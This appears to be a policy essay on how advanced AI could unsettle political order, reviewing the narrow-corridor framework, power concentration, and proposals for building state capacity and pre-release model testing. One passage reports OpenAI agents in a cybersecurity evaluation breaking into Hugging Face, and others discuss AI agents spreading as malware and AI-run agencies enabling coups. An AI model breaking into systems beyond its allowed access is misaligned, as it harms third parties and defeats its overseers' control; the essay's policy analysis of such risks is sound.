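# Institutions to protect political order during the transition to advanced AI

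## Political order and how AI could unsettle it

Political order is the set of settled arrangements that determine who may use force, who makes the rules, how power passes from one group of leaders to the next, and why people comply. When it holds, a leader who loses an election leaves office, the army stays in its barracks, and people keep paying their taxes. Wars, revolutions and new technologies have upset such arrangements before. A growing body of research covers whether advanced AI will do so again, and what a country could set up beforehand to limit the damage.

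*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) uses the economist Douglass North's definition of institutions as "the humanly devised constraints that shape human interaction". Elections are an institution in this sense, and the word also covers bodies that apply the rules, such as a tax office. State capacity is a government's ability to learn what is happening, decide what to do and then do it. A government can learn of a problem and still fail to act on it effectively. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a field evaluation in which a machine-learning model flagged bogus firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings.

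A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day, such as the newest flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The companies that train such models are called frontier developers. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Carvalho quotes a test for an agent proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which the system is given $100,000 and three months to research a market, design a product, find a manufacturer, negotiate the price and collect the revenue.

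A guardrail is an institution charged with keeping AI from damaging political order, with a defined legal power and the tools to use it. One example would be an agency with the power to examine a frontier model and forbid its release. The tools are regulatory technology, meaning technical ways to see, check or limit what AI systems and their owners do, such as a log of an agent's actions or a monitor on the chips in a data centre. Without them, the legal power is hard to enforce, just as a speed limit would be if traffic police had no radar guns. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) describes many governments as already having formal authority over digital systems but no technical means to exercise it. This gap is widest in poorer countries that depend on infrastructure they do not control.

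The transition is the period in which AI takes over much of the work of the economy and the state, and institutions have to adapt. Britain went through a comparable change as it industrialized. According to figures Carvalho cites, agriculture's share of male employment fell from 61.2% to 28.6% between 1700 and 1840. Universal suffrage and the welfare state came later, after much upheaval.

### The narrow corridor

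Much of the writing on AI and the state borrows a chart from *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson. The chart has the power of society along the bottom and the power of the state up the side. *The Narrow Corridor to Liberty*, their World Bank lecture on the book, defines society as the non-elites, whose power lies in their norms against hierarchy and their ability to mobilise. It defines the state as state institutions together with the elites who control them.

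The chart's Despotic Leviathan is a strong state with a weak society, as in China. (Leviathan is Thomas Hobbes's name for the state.) Its Absent Leviathan is a society with hardly any state, such as the Tiv of Nigeria, who used accusations of witchcraft to curb men with too much power. State and society are about equally strong in the corridor between the two. People enjoy liberty, meaning freedom from violence, threats and domination, only in this corridor, where Acemoglu and Robinson put Britain and the United States. The book doesn't plot any country's path, but *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) tries to do so for twelve countries.

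A country stays in the corridor only while the state and society both keep gaining power. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the race in *Through the Looking-Glass* in which Alice and the Red Queen run hard but stay in the same place. One of their examples is Swallowfield, a village in Wiltshire, where some inhabitants wrote a constitution in December 1596. They agreed to meet every month, hear each speaker without interruption and keep a written record of what they did. None of them earned enough to be among the village's 11 listed taxpayers, but middling people like them served as jurors, constables and overseers of the poor. Because they did the English state's local work, they had some power over it.

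Acemoglu and Robinson use the same reasoning to answer Friedrich Hayek, who feared that the welfare state would put Western countries on a road to serfdom. They argue that a stronger state is dangerous when society's control over it does not grow as well. Sweden built a large state from the 1930s with the support of a coalition of workers and farmers, and in their view it stayed free because that control grew at the same time.

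Catalyst's *Book Review* objects that the book does not define society clearly enough, and that a corridor in which citizens must run forever to keep up with the state cannot last. In MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*, Acemoglu himself says that liberty comes from people mobilising and setting limits on their rulers, not from checks and balances or clever institutional design. If he is right, an agency with an excellent statute but no public support will not protect much.

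### A state too strong, or too weak

Bullock and colleagues apply the chart to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that matches or beats nine in ten skilled adults at most kinds of mental work. They think AGI could push a free country out of the corridor on either side.

AI could make a state more despotic by reducing the work needed to watch people. Many laws are tolerable because nobody enforces them to the letter. Drivers roll through stop signs at empty crossings, and police officers mostly let them. When Tesla's self-driving software did the same, the US road-safety regulator responded with a recall in 2022. Software makes every rolling stop visible, so the regulator could insist on a standard that would seem draconian if police applied it to human drivers. Bullock and colleagues call this "perfect enforcement". They worry about a state that applies it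 to everyone, using AI models to monitor camera feeds continuously, and about old laws becoming harsher because officials can no longer overlook violations.

The opposite failure could occur if individuals and private groups adopt AGI faster than governments do. They can then build financial structures too intricate to untangle and invent synthetic identities. Billions of AI agents acting for their users may also generate more activity than any government agency can follow. The state would still have its laws but could not monitor much of the activity they govern. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further, arguing that autonomous AI draws its power from neither law nor the state, and in some cases may bypass the state altogether, dealing with it only as a customer.

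Much therefore depends on who adopts AI faster, and Bullock and colleagues do not take a position on that. Samuel Hammond, one of the three, had taken one earlier in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), an essay series published by the Foundation for American Innovation. He expects AI to weaken liberal governments on net, partly because it spreads faster through the private sector and partly because constitutions constrain the state more than they constrain firms. For instance, American law forbids employers to compel a lie-detector test, but nobody could enforce the ban once employers could detect lies from a secret recording of an employee's face.

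One failure can also lead to the other. Hammond thinks governments that come to see AI as a threat to their sovereignty will be tempted to use totalitarian methods. The attacks of September 2001 are a mild precedent. In response to attacks by 19 men, the United States built a surveillance apparatus that remained after the fear had faded.

### Decisions, agencies and votes

Bullock and colleagues trace these pressures through three levels of government, starting with individual decisions, for which they use tax audits as an example. The US Internal Revenue Service audits people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, at a high rate, and Black single mothers bear a disproportionate share of the burden. This is partly because these returns are simple enough for the agency's software to open and process cases using fixed rules, without human help. A more capable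 system could let trivial discrepancies pass and also handle the complicated returns of the rich. But nobody can punish a model for its errors as one punishes an official, and if many agencies build on the same model, a single flaw can do harm in all of them at once.

AGI could also change how government agencies are structured. Officials who deal directly with the public use their judgment in each case. In what scholars call a system-level bureaucracy, few or no such officials remain, and a central system handles routine cases, as when a computer issues speeding fines. AGI could extend this structure to work that now needs officials' judgment. An entire agency might be one AI system, running copies of itself in parallel and sharing information among them. It would be quick and consistent, and very few people would control it. In a ministry with ten thousand clerks, some will refuse an unlawful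 order or tell a newspaper about it. Replacing these clerks with AI would remove that obstacle to unlawful orders, which is why some writers fear AI-enabled coups.

The example for democratic input is the "digital twin", a model that predicts how a particular citizen would decide policy questions. Bullock and colleagues suggest that if a twin matched its owner in 99% of cases, it would be reasonable to let it stand in when the owner lacked the time or knowledge. The research they cite falls far short of that. One experiment built its twins from a short list of demographic traits and stated preferences. Another found that language models gave consistent aggregate results for simple ballots, a much easier task than standing in for a person. Bullock and colleagues also ask whether citizens who delegate their politics give up something of value. Acemoglu's account strengthens that worry, since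 a citizen whose software takes part in politics may not be mobilised at all.

### Private concentration of power

A frontier developer fits neither axis of the corridor chart. Its owners are an elite, so they fall outside society as Acemoglu and Robinson define it, and they do not run the institutions of the state either. Bullock and colleagues mostly group companies with other non-state actors, such as civil society groups and insurgents. This obscures an important difference, because AI held by millions of people weakens a state in different ways than AI held by four firms. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, count the People, the State and Enterprises separately, and add certain AI systems as a fourth actor. Counting enterprises separately is useful even if one doubts that AI systems should count as an actor. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that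 power can accumulate in corporate or state hands by different routes, and leave individuals with less control over their lives in both cases.

Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, focuses on this danger. He deliberately examines the worst case, which he calls a tail risk, meaning an outcome at the catastrophic end of what could happen. In this scenario, AI reaches human level and three "amplifiers" magnify its political effects.

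One way AI could unsettle political order is by concentrating economic power. Governments that want growth and fear falling behind China exempt AI developers from rules on land use, energy and data. Light regulation and state backing lower the developers' cost of capital, which helps them buy other firms, from energy suppliers to chip makers. Businesses that have shed staff and rebuilt their operations around a developer's models cannot easily refuse to pay when the developer raises its prices. Security concerns then draw the developers and the state together, until whoever controls the leading models can punish a company or country by cutting off its access.

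This chain depends on the leading developers having a moat, a lasting advantage that rivals cannot cheaply copy. Carvalho concedes that the chance of AI without a moat rose markedly in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. If AGI were cheap, the leading developers would have little power to coerce anyone. Profits and influence might still concentrate in the companies that sell applications, much as Google and Amazon gained more from the internet than the firms that supplied its equipment.

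Even if AI were cheap, elites could stop depending on ordinary people, and this amplifier bears most directly on democracy. Carvalho follows an account in which European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up wealth and power to democratic states because unrest endangered them and halted their factories. If machines did the work and the fighting, elites would lose that motive, and the state might also lose tax revenue. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then cook, clean and farm for the family. None of this passes through a market, so the state has no transaction to tax. Some evidence supports the point about suppressing unrest. Carvalho cites research showing that local governments in China buy facial-recognition systems after protests and that these purchases are effective at suppressing unrest. The larger claim about why elites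 accept democracy rests on one theory among several, and Carvalho acknowledges that competition between elites is another explanation.

The last amplifier is a fall in human productivity. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode program once performed like the median entrant in coding contests, and its successor beat 85% of entrants. A school student who reads this has less reason to learn to code. If enough students decide not to, the next cohort would be weaker, the same program would beat 95% of it without any improvement, and firms would automate more. Carvalho grants that the evidence so far shows AI raising productivity in customer support, medical diagnosis and software. He cites as precedents the loss of literacy after the fall of the Western Roman Empire and the damage colonialism did to indigenous societies, but both involved far more violence than the introduction of a new tool. This looks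 like the most speculative of the three amplifiers. His remedies start from competition policy.

### The printing press as a precedent

Hammond bases his expectation of upheaval on history. The first *AI and Leviathan* essay attributes the English Civil War in large part to printing. The King James Bible appeared in 1611, and the output of the presses was growing rapidly. Religious dissenters learned how many others shared their views, Parliament's control over printing all but collapsed in 1643, and within a few years the English had executed their king. Hammond also credits the press with helping to consolidate Europe's small principalities into nation-states. NAB Amplify, a broadcasting trade site, quotes him as saying that "technological regime changes precede institutional regime changes." The third *AI and Leviathan* essay starts from the assumption that widely available AI will be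 at least as destabilising as the press was.

The analogy is useful because it helps explain why new technology unsettles institutions. Institutions reflect how hard it is for people to find each other, strike bargains and monitor each other, and when that changes suddenly, the old institutions fit badly. Hammond cites the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who studied the spread of railways and the telegraph across the United States between 1817 and 1905. They found that the federal bureaucracy grew as politicians became able to monitor distant officials. In a smaller, more recent case, technology reduced the state's role. As ride-hailing apps arrived in New York, taxis fell from about 90% of trips to about 10% in five years, and the job of supervising drivers passed largely from a public commission to private platforms. Hammond admits that information technology can have opposing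 effects, so this mechanism predicts strain on institutions but not who will gain.

It gives little guidance on timing either. By the Civil War the printing press was about two centuries old. Hammond answers that the war came at the inflection point, when output began to grow explosively, but people recognise such a point in hindsight. In a conversation with the Center for Humane Technology, he says that nobody around 1611 could have foreseen the changes to come. That is in tension with the third essay, which forecasts events in four-year steps from 2024. In its forecast, tax audits collapse in the early 2030s, and by the 2040s the United States is an archipelago of small jurisdictions that would otherwise count as a failed state. Hammond offers this as informed speculation about a government that barely adapts. The dates at least let readers check it. In the first period, which runs to 2027,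 most online content becomes synthetic and crude AI agents spread as malware.

One war is also not enough to show that a change of regime had to follow, and Hammond grants that the war had many immediate causes. China printed books for centuries before Gutenberg, under what Acemoglu describes as 2,500 years of state despotism. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the same shock has different effects depending on the balance between state and society when it arrives. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Poland moved into the "narrow corridor" where state and society balance each other, Russia stayed under a despotic state, and Tajikistan's state fell apart. AI could easily divide countries in the same way, and a country's existing institutions would then matter more than when AGI arrives.

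More study of the seventeenth century may not settle the matter. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the main disputes about AI's future are philosophical disagreements over how technology changes history, and only secondarily about the technology itself. Hammond's assumption is a reasonable basis for preparing, but it is weak evidence that any particular government will fall.

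### Recommendations without a design

To keep free countries in the corridor, Bullock and colleagues recommend privacy-enhancing technologies, such as methods for analysing encrypted data without reading it. They also want more research into interpretable systems, whose workings outsiders can inspect, though they concede that the science is young. They think agencies should combine AI with human administrators who make the final decisions, and that citizens should have new ways to take part, such as large online deliberations and digital twins. They also call for scenario planning, local experiments and updated antitrust law.

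These recommendations are general, and most of the design work remains. Privacy tools need some exception for crime, and the paper suggests "authorized privacy piercing" in defined circumstances, but it leaves open who would authorise it and who could appeal. Mixed administration could mean an official who reads every file or one who approves a thousand recommendations in a morning. The paper does not propose a legal power, budget or deadline for any agency. The recommendations also depend on the goodwill of governments, and a government that is becoming despotic has the least reason to adopt tools that limit what it can see.

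Several of the institutions below could do harm as well as good. For example, a register that helps a weak state keep track of AI agents also gives a strong state more to monitor.

| Danger | How AI could bring it about | Institutions that address it |
|---|---|---|
| The state becomes too strong | Cheap surveillance, perfect enforcement, agencies that a few people control | Limits on the government's own use of AI; bodies that guard elections |
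| The state becomes too weak | Private groups adopt AI faster than government and act beyond its sight | Early investment in state capacity; government testing of models before release; registers and identities for AI agents; bodies that guard elections |
| Power concentrates in a few companies | Control of the leading models, and elites who no longer need workers | Licensed private auditors; government power to slow or stop AI development; public funds and incomes |

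## Whether to act early: markets, precaution and building state capacity

A government that builds its capacity to handle AI before a crisis must do so without knowing what it will need, but if it waits until it knows, it may have no time left. Technology changes faster than legislatures, agencies and courts can adapt to it, which scholars of regulation call the pacing problem. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) quotes a description of the resulting bind, in which lawmakers can choose only "reckless action (regulation without sufficient facts)" or "paralysis (doing nothing at all)".

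In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments avoid heavy rules for now and spend very freely on the ability to regulate later. Christoph Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation where Charlie Bullock is a senior research fellow. A different Bullock co-wrote *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*.

### The argument from four assumptions

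Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that brings a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to handle them.
3. A technology with that much civilian and military use will inevitably need some government oversight.
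4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

If oversight is coming anyway, the open questions are when it will come and how competent it will be. Detailed rules written today would probably be wrong because AI's development is so uncertain, and rules are hard to undo once companies and agencies have organised themselves around them. But a government that waits for transformative AI will lack the staff and information to respond well, and may regulate harshly or incompetently. Governments should therefore act now on measures that would help in most futures and barely slow innovation.

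The two authors do not defend the first assumption, and their argument requires only that it could be true. The third is their main answer to people who want no regulation at all. Their conclusion also depends on the claim that a state can build this capacity with little harm to innovation or freedom, which they argue for but do not list as an assumption. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), which announces the essay, grants that some safety measures do hinder innovation but says the essay is about measures that mostly do not. The sharpest criticism is that these measures may not be as harmless as they look.

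### Information and people

Some of the measures give government more information. A transparency requirement makes a company publish facts about its models, while a reporting requirement makes it send them to an agency. Publication lets academics, campaigners and other companies check the material, but a developer cannot safely publish trade secrets or the details of a dangerous capability, though it can send them to an agency with secure systems. Winter and Bullock want both requirements. They would leave transparency rules to states such as California until Congress passes a national one, but keep reporting federal because states generally lack the means to handle sensitive files.

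The existing laws divide roughly along these lines. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make frontier developers publish safety policies similar to those they already wrote voluntarily. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI demands more detail, including a report on how each model complies with the company's safety framework, and some of this goes to the European AI Office. The Biden administration proposed a federal rule requiring developers to report on internal safety tests and on how they protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. By the essay's estimate, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. This estimate excludes the work needed to prepare the emails, though developers do much of it anyway. No company objected to the basic idea, but some conservatives objected to the rule's legal basis, the Defense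 Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

Laws that require AI incident reporting can miss some incidents because of how they are worded. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* uses the break-in to examine the EU's reporting requirement and finds key limits in it. Similar incidents could go unreported unless regulators interpret the Act in light of its purpose. US state laws may be no better at covering them.

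Whistleblowers can reveal what a company doesn't disclose. California already forbids employers to punish workers who report a breach of the law, but an AI model can be dangerous even if no one has broken the law. Winter and Bullock give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Releasing a similar model without warning would probably have been legal. SB 53 does protect people who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address such risks, so it doesn't cover an engineer who discovers one by chance. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced, would protect anyone who tells the government about a "substantial and specific" danger. American railway workers already have similar protection when they report hazards. Employers would face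 an occasional frivolous lawsuit, and some risk to trade secrets if the law is too broad.

Agencies also need secure ways to share what they learn with each other and with allies. Britain's AI Security Institute shares results of its model tests with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The essay recommends having such channels in routine use before an emergency, because nobody can set them up in a week. Competition authorities could confirm that developers may exchange certain safety findings without breaching antitrust law.

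All of this needs people who can understand the reports, and Winter and Bullock rank hiring above everything else. Private pay can exceed government pay by orders of magnitude. Bullock (2026) mentions ten-figure offers from Meta to AI researchers. Britain gives its institute about ten times as much money as CAISI gets, and Bullock considers even that far too little. The proposals include higher pay, a "reserve corps" of private experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency, and less pressure on EU bodies to balance nationalities when they recruit. But experts are not enough, since better modellers would not have helped the tax department that had no procedure for acting on warnings about bogus firms.

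### Rules that wait and definitions that change

An if-then rule takes effect only when a stated condition occurs. For example, a legislature could require a developer to meet a set security standard before releasing a model if testers find that the model can guide a novice in making a pathogen. Companies bear no burden until then, and politicians debate the rule while they are calm. A related approach, management-based regulation, requires companies to reduce their risks but lets them choose how.

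An if-then rule is difficult to apply because someone has to measure its trigger, and a developer facing an expensive duty has a strong incentive to dispute the measurement. One reader of Bullock's July article commented that deciding when to use the option is the harder problem, which the article barely addresses. Jack Clark of Anthropic describes a possible indicator in his newsletter *Import AI 456* (Clark, 2026). It comes from work by the economist Anton Korinek and co-authors, who modelled what happens when AI automates AI research. In their baseline simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to explosive growth in about six years. They suggest tracking how much of this research AI already does, as an early warning. AI companies hold those figures, so a trigger based on them would need a reporting duty.

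Definitions also go out of date. California's SB 1047, a safety bill for the most capable AI models, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The legislature passed it in the summer of 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock conclude that the threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months of the bill's passage, and that changing it would have taken another bill. They would let an agency write and update the definition.

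The example is good, but it doesn't prove quite that much. The $6 million covers the final training run but not the earlier experiments. The threshold would still have covered any model that cost more than $100 million, though it would have missed a cheaper one of similar ability. It is also unclear what an agency should have done in January 2025, since a threshold below $6 million could have covered the small companies that the $100 million figure was probably meant to reassure. Earlier drafts of SB 1047 had a definition that was easier to update, and the fixed sum was likely added to win over startups. Perhaps the better lesson is that training cost is a poor measure of danger, in which case an agency needs tests of what models can do more than the power to change the threshold.

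The EU's AI Act has a similar problem. The AI Office has wide discretion over which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk, but the Act attaches duties to models rather than to the companies that make them. It is therefore often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one, with the full set of duties, or as a version of the old one.

Lawmakers can also close off options by forbidding rules. In June 2025, a budget bill in the US Congress contained a ban, initially for ten years, on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. This was a sweeping form of preemption, in which national law overrides state law. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023, so the ban would have been hard to reverse, and Congress would have been unlikely to replace the lost state laws soon. Winter and Bullock accept that federal law should eventually override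 some state rules, but only after Congress has decided on its own approach.

### Leaving it to markets and courts

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is the best-known advocate of leaving AI developers alone. Thierer (2022) accepts that some concerns about algorithms deserve a serious response, but sees an equally strong public interest in making AI widely available. He calls his approach permissionless innovation, and in R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* he contrasts it with "mother, may I" policies, which require inventors to get approval before they start. His best historical example is the commercial internet. In an interview with the venture capital firm a16z, he argues that America let companies innovate first and regulated later, while other regions did the reverse and saw no comparable burst of innovation.

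Winter and Bullock largely agree about the internet. They add the example of nuclear power, where overregulation has arguably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths because people kept breathing smoke from fuels that reactors could have replaced. But they reply that the nuclear age also produced weapons, which nobody thinks private citizens should be free to buy. If AI becomes as important in war, they argue, the government will step in whatever its philosophy, and it will do so better if it has prepared. They suspect that many people who oppose all preparation tacitly assume AI will never become that powerful.

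Thierer's principle is compatible with this reply. According to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he thinks experiments should proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should address specific abuses. A government can apply that test only if it has staff who can recognise a concrete threat. The remaining disagreement is about whether to trust the agency that employs them.

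*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart 2025), a post for the American Enterprise Institute, reaches a similar position using the idea of a real option from finance. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later, and it is valuable when the future is uncertain. Rinehart argues that regulators hold such an option over AI and should be slow to use it. They also already have plenty to work with, including more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI. But the option is worth little to a regulator without the staff or information to exercise it. Rinehart himself thinks detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, and detection is most of what Winter and Bullock want governments to fund.

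Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, would rely on the common law, the general rules on matters such as negligence, contract and fraud that judges have developed case by case. These rules concern wrongs and relationships, so they still apply when the tools change. ChatGPT once falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. American law can handle such a case without a new statute, because defamation has never required a human author. In 1983 a Georgia court upheld liability for a phone book misprint that changed a repair shop's slogan from "Get it in gear" to "Get it in rear".

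His best historical example is the elevator. In 1854 Elisha Otis stood on a raised platform in New York and had an assistant cut the rope, to show that his safety brake would hold. People stayed wary, and a department store that installed a passenger elevator in 1857 took it out because customers would not ride. Courts dealt with accidents under the ordinary duty of reasonable care. Legislatures then added rules, some of which made little sense. Minnesota, for example, required licensed attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

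Dickinson's more recent cautionary example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to stop hackers from breaking into government and other sensitive systems. Ten years later Congress extended it to practically every machine on the internet. Its ban on exceeding "authorized access" could then cover an employee who checked personal email at work. Prosecutors and employers relied on this breadth until the Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021.

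But a court needs an injury, a plaintiff and a cause it can trace. Dickinson concedes that AI can make the cause harder to trace. A self-driving truck might accelerate into stopped traffic because of the weightings in a neural network, with no single programming decision to blame. He points to doctrines that could help, such as strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. These may well be enough for trucks, which, like elevators, fail one at a time, so courts can learn from each case before the next. A disaster on a national scale might give courts only one case, against a defendant that could not pay. Dickinson's account of elevators is also too one-sided, since some of the special statutes required safety clutches and automatic doors, which few riders today would give up.

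### Precaution and prediction

The precautionary principle reverses the burden of proof and, in its strictest form, forbids anything that might endanger the public until its maker proves it safe. Winter and Bullock call this strict form simply bad policy, and it would rule out transformative AI for the foreseeable future. A better version applies to catastrophes, and holds that even a tiny chance of an unlimited loss, such as human extinction, outweighs a large chance of a finite gain. Benefits can still come after a delay, but humanity cannot recover from extinction. Several proposals to halt or delay superintelligence rest on this reasoning.

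The Montreal Protocol is probably the essay's best precedent for acting firmly on a global danger, although the essay cites it for a different purpose. Governments used it to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the damage reversed. But they knew which chemicals to limit and what harm they were preventing, and nobody yet knows the equivalent for AI. Winter and Bullock also doubt that restricting AI in democracies would make the world safer, since authoritarian states would carry on. The Protocol is slight evidence against this, because it shows that states can agree on limits when the harm is plain. Their stronger point is that AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. In that case, both restricting AI and developing it risk unlimited losses, and the argument no longer favours caution.

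Precaution also depends on the people who apply it. Dickinson uses the US Food and Drug Administration to show how their incentives can go wrong. The public blames officials who approve a drug that proves harmful, but when officials delay a good drug, nobody can identify the patients it would have saved. Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026), on the podcast *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, discuss another risk in the European approach, which is regulating without the expertise to enforce the rules.

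Advocates of anticipatory governance are more optimistic and think regulators can predict where a technology is heading and have good rules ready in time. The best historical support for this view comes from failures to look ahead, and Winter and Bullock give two examples. Epidemiologists in early 2020 dismissed COVID-19 as less prevalent than flu. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or reverse, while the industry kept growing at roughly 25% a year. In both cases, simply extrapolating the growth trend would have produced a better forecast.

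However, the energy agency employed professional forecasters, so the solar example is also a reason to be wary of relying on them. The essay's own counterexample is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress tried to get ahead of home taping. The personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost at once. Fast AI progress would make such prediction even harder. Arizona State University's *Responsible innovation and AI acceleration* (2025) examines whether current frameworks for responsible innovation could cope with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems become increasingly able to improve themselves. Winter and Bullock admit that they are predicting too, but their forecast is much easier to get right because they predict only that governments will need expertise and leave open which rules the experts will write.

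### What a 5% chance is worth

The word "radical" is mostly about money. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend an "almost unlimited" amount on keeping their options open. Even if a measure has a 95% chance of being a waste, they argue, a 5% chance of some positive effect on the most important invention in history would justify the cost a thousand times over. (Clark quotes a softer wording, "extraordinary" in place of "almost unlimited".)

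A $1 billion programme with a 5% chance of success has an expected benefit of a thousand times its cost, or $1 trillion, only if success is worth $20 trillion. "Some positive impact" could be worth far less. If success would avert $100 billion of damage, the expected benefit is $5 billion, which is $4 billion more than the programme costs. But if the best alternative use of the money would have produced $3 billion of benefits, the programme's advantage falls to $2 billion. A new power can also do harm, through a botched rule or an abusive official, and a 2% chance of $100 billion of damage would eliminate that advantage.

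The net value is *pB − A − qH*, where *p* is the chance of a benefit *B*, *A* is the value of the best alternative use of the money, and *q* is the chance of a harm *H*. The table applies this formula to invented figures, in billions of dollars.

| Assumptions | Expected benefit | Cost or best alternative | Expected harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of a $100 billion benefit, counting only the money spent | 5 | 1 | 0 | +4 |
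| The same, counting the best alternative | 5 | 3 | 0 | +2 |
| The same, with a 2% chance of $100 billion in harm | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| The same, with a 4% chance of harm | 5 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Benefit and harm both $20 trillion, 2% chance of harm | 1,000 | 3 | 400 | +597 |
| Benefit and harm both $20 trillion, 6% chance of harm | 1,000 | 3 | 1,200 | −203 |

Winter and Bullock are right that money matters little when the stakes are huge, as the last two rows show. But whether the answer is positive or negative then depends almost entirely on whether the measure is more likely to help or to harm, and spending more does not settle that. They warn against counterproductive measures and limit their claim to measures that seem likely to do net good, but this assumes the answer to the hardest part of the calculation.

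"Almost unlimited" also ignores diminishing returns. The first billion dollars might hire excellent people, while the hundredth might raise the chance of success by only 0.01 percentage points. With $20 trillion at stake, that increase is worth $2 billion, less than the $3 billion from the alternative. The calculation still supports spending far more than CAISI gets today, especially on things that are hard to abuse, such as expert staff. Measures with legal force require a closer look at *q*.

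### Misuse, industry and the cost of waiting

Winter and Bullock consider the risk that new regulatory powers will do harm because regulators who have them may look for reasons to use them. They answer that reporting duties and expert staff are not major powers, that deliberately weakening regulators is short-sighted, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. Clark agrees with all their recommendations but disputes this answer, noting that a sufficiently motivated government can use an authority far more forcefully than its drafters intended. The history of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act supports his point. Bullock has since written that he cannot promise that nobody will abuse the new authorities.

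White House oversight, which the essay counts among the safeguards, may itself be the problem, because a president who wants to misuse an agency's new expertise would be in charge of that oversight. Another reader of Bullock's article pointed out that on June 29, 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission, until then an independent regulator, at will.

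Winter and Bullock do not propose wider emergency powers, which many people worried about AI catastrophes have wanted, because they take the risk of abuse seriously. They cite the dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, in which, as they see it, the government used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. Courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. In a real emergency, though, a government might need those same powers. One safeguard they suggest is to let officials use only law-following AI, which is designed to refuse illegal orders.

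Flexibility can also reduce democratic legitimacy, because an agency that skips public consultation acts faster but denies people a chance to object. The essay responds that unprepared governments are more likely to end up with something much less democratic, such as the secret "AGI Manhattan Project" that the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner considers inevitable. It also argues that leaving oversight to private bodies would still require a competent public office to license the auditors.

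Another suspicion is that the whole approach suits the industry. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, raised "industry convenience concerns" with Bullock in its podcast *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*. Taxpayers bear most of the cost, and developers get years without heavy rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both support more government testing of models. Rinehart says companies often want regulation because it reduces their legal risk, citing Meta's support for a federal law on children's apps. Bullock says companies should benefit, because the public may one day demand regulation and companies would want it to be competent. The benefits to industry don't make the measures bad. The essay's answer to people who want stricter rules is that a treaty banning frontier development has no realistic chance of passing soon, so they should take what is available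 and keep campaigning. But a developer that accepts reporting now can fight binding rules later, when it may be richer and, if Carvalho is right, harder for the state to do without.

Waiting may also close off options. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. Winter and Bullock say that capacity takes years to build, so a government that starts now could still finish too late to use it. Some losses are also permanent. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that if a foreign power steals a model's weights, no later law can get them back. Yet they recommend mainly voluntary standards for securing weights, with compliance a condition of federal grants and contracts. A binding rule on weight security now might preserve more options than it removes.

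## Government testing of AI models before release

Winter and Bullock want governments to employ people who can examine a frontier model and understand what they find. Britain and the United States already have offices for this. Both do pre-release testing, in which a government body or outside expert examines a model before the public can use it. Neither office can block a release or make a company hand over a model.

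### Two offices that work by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), originally called the AI Safety Institute, is part of Britain's science and technology department. It has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By May 2024, its technical team had more than 30 researchers. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration.

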